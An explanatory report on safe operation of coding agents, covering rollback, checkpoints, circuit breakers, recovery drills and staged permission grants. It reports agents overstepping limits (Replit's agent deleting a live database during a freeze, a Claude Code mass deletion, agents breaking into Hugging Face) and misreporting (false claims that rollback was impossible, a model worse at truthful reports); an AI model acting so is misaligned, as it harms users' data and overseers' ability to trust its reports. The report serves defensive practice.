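Retrying from the same position rarely rescues a stuck agent. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed, and the run ended when it failed the same requirement five times in a row.

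Agents that carried on stopped making progress first. Agents that restarted with notes from earlier attempts finished more tasks. Agents that could return to a checkpoint of their choice, also with notes, finished the most tasks with both models tested. A second model that reviewed each action for safety didn't reliably help, and it made the stronger model's results much worse.

A company could stop a run after a few identical failures, rewind it once and then hand it to a person. For a mechanical job, such as updating a package, a fixed script may be good enough. If an agent lacks a permission it needs, its run should go straight to a person.

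### Undo an edit without erasing later work

If the agent has committed its edits to a branch, the developer can revert the commit. Many agents also save checkpoints between commits. Anthropic says Claude Code saves one before each user prompt, keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, and deletes the snapshots after about 30 days by default. Rewinding to a checkpoint restores only what the agent changed with its file-editing tools. It does not restore files deleted by a shell command or undo most edits by other agents it started.

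The file-operation log in OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, also misses the effects of shell commands. OpenDev covers these by saving the project to a second, hidden Git repository at every step that modifies files. Frequent snapshots can be fast. In tests of *Planarian* (2026), a system that takes a snapshot after every tool call, its snapshots added 1% to the running time of administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots.

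*DeltaBox* (2026) points out that when a rewind restores only files, a program still running in the sandbox no longer matches the files on disk. Unless the snapshot includes running programs, the developer should restart them after a rewind.

Some systems roll back automatically. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes one that takes a snapshot before any command that might change something, restores it if the command reports an error, and otherwise discards it. But a command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, so this system would discard the snapshot needed to restore the folder. It is safer to keep snapshots until somebody has looked at the result.

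Restoring an old version can also do damage of its own. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had software edit a file as an agent would, in some cases let a second writer change it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Remove only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
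| Nobody touches the file | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Works and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The same thing happened in a database where the agent had created a table and a colleague had then added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. In Git, a command to undo the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. These small, made-up cases show how an undo can fail, but not how often. They are still a good reason to name the exact commit to undo, and to have a person handle the file when edits overlap.

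### Switch off a bad release or a bad agent

The quickest fallback for a bad release is a feature flag or a similar switch. *FastCI* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from ByteDance. The FastCI system chooses which tests to run on each change to the company's software for training language models, and a wrong choice could let a fault through. One configuration field controls two levels of rollback. The first sends new changes to the existing test system instead of FastCI, and the second disables FastCI entirely.

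The switch is useful only because the old system still works. ByteDance kept using the old rules for changes that affect only configuration files, so part of the fallback was in daily use. A fallback that nobody has run for a year may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

The invented company also needs a way to stop its agent everywhere, since an update to the model or harness can affect every developer at once. An administrator could revoke the agent's access to the model and to the code server. Because the agent has its own account, the team can then list everything it merged since the update and switch off the flags.

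Switching to another model is a riskier fallback than stopping. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic downgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 may have contributed to the deletion.

### Choose when the fallback starts by itself

A circuit breaker is software that stops an operation after a set number of failures. After a pause, it lets a few attempts through and resumes normal work only if they succeed. Auto mode works similarly when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

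Raising the breaker's threshold reduces false alarms but delays its response to real problems. Suppose the invented company's breaker stops all the agent's merges when too many of a day's 100 changes turn out to be faulty. Normally one in 100 is faulty, but about once every 50 days an update raises this to five in 100. With staged release, each faulty change costs $1,000 on average, so the four extra faults cost $4,000 a day until the breaker stops the merges. A false alarm also costs $1,000, in delayed work and time spent investigating.

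| Faulty changes in a day that open the breaker | Healthy days with a false alarm | Average time to catch a bad update | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 1.1 days | $170 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.3 days | $126 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.8 days | $145 |

Four is the best threshold here. Without staged release, a threshold of three would be better, because each fault would cost $10,000 and a late reaction would cost ten times as much. For irreversible losses, such as a deleted database, the threshold should be one, because the company shouldn't wait for a second loss before acting.

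Whether software or a person should trigger the fallback also depends on what the fallback does. Software can switch off a feature flag on its own, because a mistake only delays one feature. Restoring a database by mistake discards every order placed since the backup, so a person should make that decision.

### Prepare for what rollback cannot undo

Returning to old code does not reverse what the new code did to the outside world. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a developer who reverts a local file after its contents have gone out in a release. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. Several common effects fail at least one of them:

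| Effect | What remains after rollback | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| A sent message | The recipients have it | A queue that holds messages before they go out |
| A payment | The money has moved | A tested way to issue refunds |
| A published secret | Anyone may have copied it | A quick way to cancel and replace the secret |
| A change to the database's structure | The old code may not find the columns it needs | Old columns that stay until the release is complete |
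| Data from the faulty version | The wrong records are still there | A version number on each record, and a repair script |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the discount code saved the wrong price in 3,000 orders, switching off its flag would prevent more errors but leave the 3,000 wrong prices in the accounts. With a version number on each order, the team could at least find the affected orders.

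Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes an agent that had permission to delete temporary Office files and instead deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. The terminal commands bypassed the Trash, and the owner recovered the photos only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, this protects only the deletions it covers, so the delay should apply to every way an agent can delete data.

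Staged writes go further by keeping the agent's changes away from the real files until a person accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests this with a file system called YoloFS, which also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also destroyed files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as normal, but the changes were still staged for the user's approval.

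The result is promising, but the test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, both the agent and the user could overlook a missing file among hundreds of legitimate changes.

Messages and payments need a different kind of staging because they leave the company's systems. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds them in an outbox until the whole task has passed its checks. A simpler option is a dry run, in which the command lists what it would do without doing it. The list should include totals, because many people who wouldn't read 50,000 file names would notice that the number is too high.

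If an action has already taken effect, the team may be able to compensate for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the standard method, called a saga, which divides a long operation into small steps and pairs each step with an action that counteracts it. If an order fails after payment, for example, the software returns the item to stock and refunds the customer. This doesn't restore the earlier state exactly, because the customer has seen the charge and may wait days for the money.

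The team has to write the undo step before the agent acts. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that does the work and one that reverses it. For instance, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of the database's structure and rows, because they couldn't be reconstructed afterwards. CoAgent marks emails and payments as unrecoverable and holds them back until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

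Recovery can also repeat an action. If an agent pays a supplier, crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the payment, it may pay again. Giving each payment a unique number lets the payment service reject the duplicate. Such precautions seem rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

### Two deletions and what came back

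*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also classifies public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where the outcome was known, 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly permanent. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so the true share of permanent ones may be lower.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the community Lemkin founded for people who run software companies, the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which he had not expected.

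The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, he tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's public instructions already described a rollback that included database changes. In the public reports where the agent's reaction was known, 11% of agents gave a false account of what had happened, sometimes with invented recovery steps.

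The deletion is well established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed it. The evidence for the recovery is mainly Lemkin's own account, but he was angry with Replit and had little reason to understate the loss. Fortune (2025) describes a manual recovery, while Lemkin credited the rollback, and it isn't clear how long the recovery took or whether every record came back.

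Replit has since separated development databases from live ones. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can restore a live database to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Restoring the database doesn't restore the app's code, so a customer who needs both also has to roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

In the second case, from September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer had asked it to repair some software using copies, without touching the working files. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the working files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the junctions and deleted the originals.

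The deletion also destroyed the project's Git history, which was on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost the contents. The developer apparently had no complete copy elsewhere. Other users suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but TechRadar doesn't report whether either worked. Claude Code's checkpoints probably wouldn't have helped, because they don't cover deletions by shell commands.

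The evidence for this account is much weaker than for the one about Replit. It comes from a single Reddit post, which its author later deleted, and TechRadar's first headline included the word "allegedly". Still, the mechanism is plausible and the precautions take little effort. A dry run that followed the junctions would have counted about 55,550 files, when the developer expected to lose about 7,300. A copy of the project on another server would have limited the loss to the work since the last upload.

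Lemkin recovered his data because Replit kept earlier versions that the agent had not destroyed. PocketOS also depended on backups outside its control. A company should set up its own backups in advance, in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open and where nobody can delete anything for a fixed period. It should also write down the recovery steps, so that nobody has to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

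### Run a recovery drill

A team only knows that a backup works once somebody has restored it. The invented company could hold a monthly drill in which an engineer who didn't write the instructions picks a recent backup, restores it to a separate set of servers, starts the matching version of the code and checks that recent orders and totals are correct. On the same day, the team can switch off a harmless feature flag, return a test service to its previous version and disable the agent to see whether running sessions stop.

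The team should time each step and use the results in the loss formula. T starts when the fault reaches users, so the team must also add the usual time before anyone notices, which is in its incident log. The company has so far assumed that it can reverse a faulty change in two hours. If the total is five hours, a fault that escapes every stage of the release costs $25,000 instead of $10,000. Since 8% of faulty changes get that far, the average cost of a faulty change rises from $1,000 to $2,200.

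Restoring data reduces the second term. An outage costs the company $5,000 an hour, so a 12-hour restore costs $60,000, plus the value of any records created since the backup. Without a backup, the company would lose $1,000,000. It expects such a deletion about once in 500 days with its current, narrower credentials, so a reliable backup cuts the second term from $2,000 to $120 a day.

If one backup in five failed to restore, the figure would be $496 a day. A monthly drill that found and fixed such failures would save about $11,000 a month and take roughly a day of an engineer's time.

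Recovery times in drills tend to be optimistic because everyone is awake and knows what is coming. The company can correct for this by holding some drills without warning. It should use the average recovery time in the formula but also look at the slowest, because an outage that costs $5,000 an hour would use up its $500,000 in the bank in 100 hours.

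## Widen or narrow the agent's permissions on evidence

A company that has practised recovery can afford to supervise its agent less, at least in work it knows how to undo. It can loosen supervision the way it releases code, one stage at a time, moving on only if the results so far are good enough. The invented company might use four stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | What ends the stage | Who grants it |
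|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | Read code and propose edits that a developer makes | A credential that cannot write | Suggestions take more time than they save | The developer |
| Act with approval | Edit on its own branch; a person approves sensitive actions and every merge | About 50 tasks with mostly usable suggestions, and a working sandbox | An attempt to get around a limit | The team that owns the code |
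| Act alone on low-risk work | Merge one type of reversible change after automatic checks | 500 changes of that type without a fault, and a tested rollback | An unauthorised action, a rise in rollbacks or a new model | The owner of the affected system |
| Act alone more widely | Merge several types of reversible change | The same record for each added type | The same events, or a failed recovery drill | The owner and whoever is responsible for outages |

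A stage should apply to one type of work, because the same agent could safely update documentation without approval but still need approval to change the checkout page. Irreversible actions need a person's approval at every stage.

A named person other than the developer who runs the agent should decide each promotion to unsupervised work, since a developer who is tired of prompts has an interest in approving it. Software or any engineer on call should be able to trigger a demotion without a meeting. Wrongly demoting a type of work with five changes a day costs the company five unnecessary reviews, or $150, each day until someone corrects the mistake. Actions that the sandbox blocked should also count against the agent, because the same attempt might succeed once the agent has wider permissions.

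### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fraction r of an agent's changes are faulty and the faults are independent. The chance that n changes in a row are all clean is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r. This is the rule of three that limited what the company could conclude about q. After 300 clean changes, the company can say that the failure rate is probably under 1%, but it needs 30,000 clean changes to say that the rate is probably under 0.01%.

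The acceptable fault rate depends on what a fault costs. If a missed fault costs $10,000, the company's reviews pay for themselves when more than 0.6% of changes are faulty. It takes 500 clean changes (3/0.006) to show that a type of work has a fault rate below that. Staged release cuts the average cost of a fault to $1,000, which raises the break-even rate to 6% and reduces the number of clean changes needed to 50.

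The company shouldn't drop review entirely, although even its riskier changes are faulty only 2% of the time, below the 6% at which review becomes worthwhile. The $1,000 rests on an assumption about how many faults the canary catches, and rare faults, such as charging every customer twice, can cost far more than the average. Still, the more cheaply a company can reverse faults, the less evidence it needs before it relaxes review.

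The same calculation gives a very different answer for irreversible actions. Suppose an engineer spends two minutes, or $2, checking each of the ten daily actions that touch production, and catches half of the disastrous ones. If each disaster would cost $1,000,000, the check pays for itself when more than 0.0004% of the actions are disastrous. Showing that the rate is lower would take 750,000 clean actions, or about 205 years. Even with a backup that cuts the loss to $60,000, it would take 45,000 clean actions, or about 12 years. A clean record can therefore justify less review of reversible work but seldom justifies letting the agent take irreversible actions unsupervised.

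While people still review the agent's changes, the company must count a fault that a reviewer catches as a failure by the agent. Otherwise the record measures the agent and the reviewer together, and doesn't show how well the agent would do after a promotion removes the reviewer. Some faults also take time to appear, so a change should count as clean only after all users have had it for a couple of weeks.

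Broad categories accumulate evidence faster. If the company treats its 40 low-risk changes a day as one type of work, it reaches 500 changes in less than two weeks. If it splits them into eight types with five changes a day each, every type takes 100 days. But the broad category could hide one bad type among seven good ones.

A strict target will also reject many good agents. If 0.2% of an agent's changes are faulty, it has only a 37% chance of producing 500 clean ones. The company could decide in advance to test about 790 changes and allow one fault, which supports the same claim of a failure rate under 0.6% and raises the agent's chance of passing to 53%. It shouldn't restart the count after every fault and wait for a clean run, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% will eventually produce 300 clean changes in a row by luck. This takes about 1,900 changes on average, or 19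 days at 100 changes a day.

All of this assumes that faults are independent. If 300 changes contain the same generated date function, which fails only on the last day of February, their clean record in June is hardly better evidence than one clean change.

### When to restart the count

A record applies to a particular model, harness, set of tools and type of work. In the benchmarks on overeager actions, rates differed widely between products running the same model, so a company that changes its harness can't assume the old rate still holds.

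New models come out too often for any one model to build up a long record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says Claude Opus 5.5 was released on September 22, 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. If the invented company had used Opus 5.5 from its release until Fable 5.2 came out, it would have had a record of 4,800 changes over 48 days. Even with no failures, that record would have shown only that the failure rate was probably under 0.06%.

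The old model's record is still partly useful after the model changes, because the company's tests, databases and hazards stay the same. The company could count each old change as a tenth of a new one. With 3,000 clean changes from the old model, it would start at 300 and need 200 more. The tenth is a guess, but the company can improve it by checking how much failure rates moved when it switched models before. It can also have the new model redo several hundred finished tasks in a sandbox and compare the results with the old model's. This should show whether the new model is clearly worse, though it won't reveal rare failures.

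A new tool restarts the count only for the work it affects. If the agent gains a tool for changing database structure, its record on documentation is still valid. A new type of work needs its own count, starting from zero. The agents that Do and colleagues tested made far more unrequested deletions when they reorganised files than when they wrote code, so even a long record of well-written code would not have predicted those deletions.

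### How AI companies hold back new models

OpenAI's experience shows why a newer model shouldn't inherit its predecessor's permissions. In September 2026 the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it went ahead without asking for permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

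Because of the false reports, a record of behaviour based on an agent's own summaries can make a less honest model look safer than an honest one. The count should come from command logs and the code server instead.

Holding back a release protects customers, but a model can still do damage while the company uses it internally. Mint reports that many of the publicly known security incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. In one incident, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

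In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* explains that the wait should stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

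The extension rule depends on results, whereas the 14-day wait depends only on elapsed time. Time alone is weak grounds for promotion, because a wait produces evidence only if somebody tests the model during it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate for a danger as great as self-improving AI. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, which the rule exempts. It compares the rule to a file of written instructions for a coding agent, and says one of its author's agents ignored such a file and pushed code twice.

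METR, the nonprofit that has assessed Anthropic's models and safety practices since October, may be able to check whether the company keeps to the wait. An ordinary company can more easily enforce a wait for a new coding model, without relying on a promise, by withholding the model's credential for the code server until the tests are finished.

### Let developers set the pace, or require formal grants

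Zup lets developers decide when to trust its agent, CodeGen. In approval mode, a person confirms every edit and shell command, while the agent reads files without asking. Pinto and colleagues observed that developers typically start in this mode and switch to autonomous mode as their confidence grows. They consider this choice critical for adoption, and it takes almost no work to administer. But they give no failure rates for the two modes, and they leave open whether software could adjust supervision based on a task's complexity and reversibility and the agent's past success.

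One developer's experience is also a small sample. At 100 prompts each, the invented company's 4,000 daily prompts would occupy about 40 developers, each handling two or three changes a day. After 20 working days without a fault, a developer has seen 50 clean changes, which supports only the claim that the fault rate is under 6%. Across the company, the total is 2,000 clean changes, which supports a claim of under 0.15%.

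Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code users decide for themselves how much to let the agent do without approval, experienced users allow more than new ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

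Anthropic interprets this as users learning how to supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures could also reflect growing complacency. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users do not interrupt the agent in more than 90% of turns.

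The data don't show which reading is right. Users who stop approving each action can no longer refuse one at the prompt, so they could interrupt more often even if they were paying less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day and may have worked differently from the start.

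The reasons for interrupting suggest that people mostly do it to steer the work. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. The research doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed. Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands did measure this, and found that testers refused fewer of the commands as a session went on. But those testers were answering prompts, so the result may not apply to people who watch an agent work.

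Interrupting an agent works well when it is slowly building the wrong thing, but it's a poor defence against sudden deletion, because even an attentive observer needs time to react. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Some turns are also longer than most people will watch a screen. In early 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that position, but its data suggest that having a person check only the irreversible actions would be practical. In its sample of actions from customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 32 of the invented company's 4,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and a person could check them in about an hour. The 0.8% is a rough estimate,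 because a model made it from single actions without information about the systems around them.

Formal grants replace the developer's confidence with a written claim that somebody can test. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose such a document for banks and similar companies. Each profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model, harness, set of tools and set of credentials. It sorts actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to creating further agents. Their example for a coding agent looks like this:

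| Part of the profile | Content |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Plans and carries out coding work; a person approves every merge to a protected branch and every deployment |
| Setting | Internal services only, not systems that customers use |
| Permitted actions | Read code, run tests, draft code, open and comment on pull requests |
| Prohibited actions | Merge, deploy, change access controls, branch protection or the build pipeline, access secrets |
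| Minimum result | No attempt at a catastrophic action during testing, however good the average performance |
| Expiry | After one month, or on any material change to the model, tools or controls |

The classes are a useful starting point, but a company should adapt them. Hsu and colleagues put both production deployments and permission changes in the irreversible class. That seems too strict for deploying a new page behind a feature flag, though it fits a deployment that rewrites stored data.

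Their most useful idea is to classify supervision by what people actually do. If a bank's settings require approval but the logs record reviewers accepting everything almost immediately, the profile has to list the agent as largely autonomous. To measure attention, the bank can plant harmless but wrong proposals and block them before they take effect. Planting one a week for each of the invented company's 40 developers would produce 160 results in four weeks, enough to tell a team that catches most errors from one that catches few. Hsu and colleagues warn that such tests need safeguards so that managers don't use them to punish people.

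A profile can be based on the company's own description, its own tests or an independent assessor's tests. Profiles are still a draft proposal, and nobody has shown that agents with them fail less often. They could also create a lot of paperwork. The bank BNY has more than 125 live AI uses on its platform, and renewing each one's profile monthly would mean at least 1,500 renewals a year. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest a shared profile for the platform, with most of the individual profiles generated automatically from the platform's settings.

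A company can combine the two practices by setting the loosest stage it allows for each type of work and letting developers choose a stricter one. New users then get the gradual start that worked at Zup, and nobody can give the agent more freedom than the company's pooled record supports.

### The work that strict stages give up

An agent kept at a lower stage than it deserves does less useful work than it could. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that keeping a model within scope trades off against "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, and OpenAI gave up that improvement when it shelved the model. Anthropic argues that people already give models less autonomy than the models can handle. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while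 human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

For low-risk, reversible work, this objection is largely right. Reviewing the invented company's 40 safest changes costs $1,200 a day and catches one fault every 25 days, so it prevents losses of at most $400 a day. Reviewing a trial of 500 such changes costs $15,000. The company could settle for 100 clean changes, which cost $3,000 to review and support a fault rate under 3%, if it releases the work in stages and quickly narrows the agent's permissions when faults appear.

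Being strict about production actions has very little downside, because the ten daily checks cost $20 and the agent can do other work while it waits.

The company can also give the agent more freedom without trusting it more. Anthropic's sandbox, for example, removed most approval prompts without first requiring a long clean record. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that agents that act without any approval may be safer than agents that depend on an inattentive person, if software blocks everything outside their limits and the company has tested how they stop and recover.
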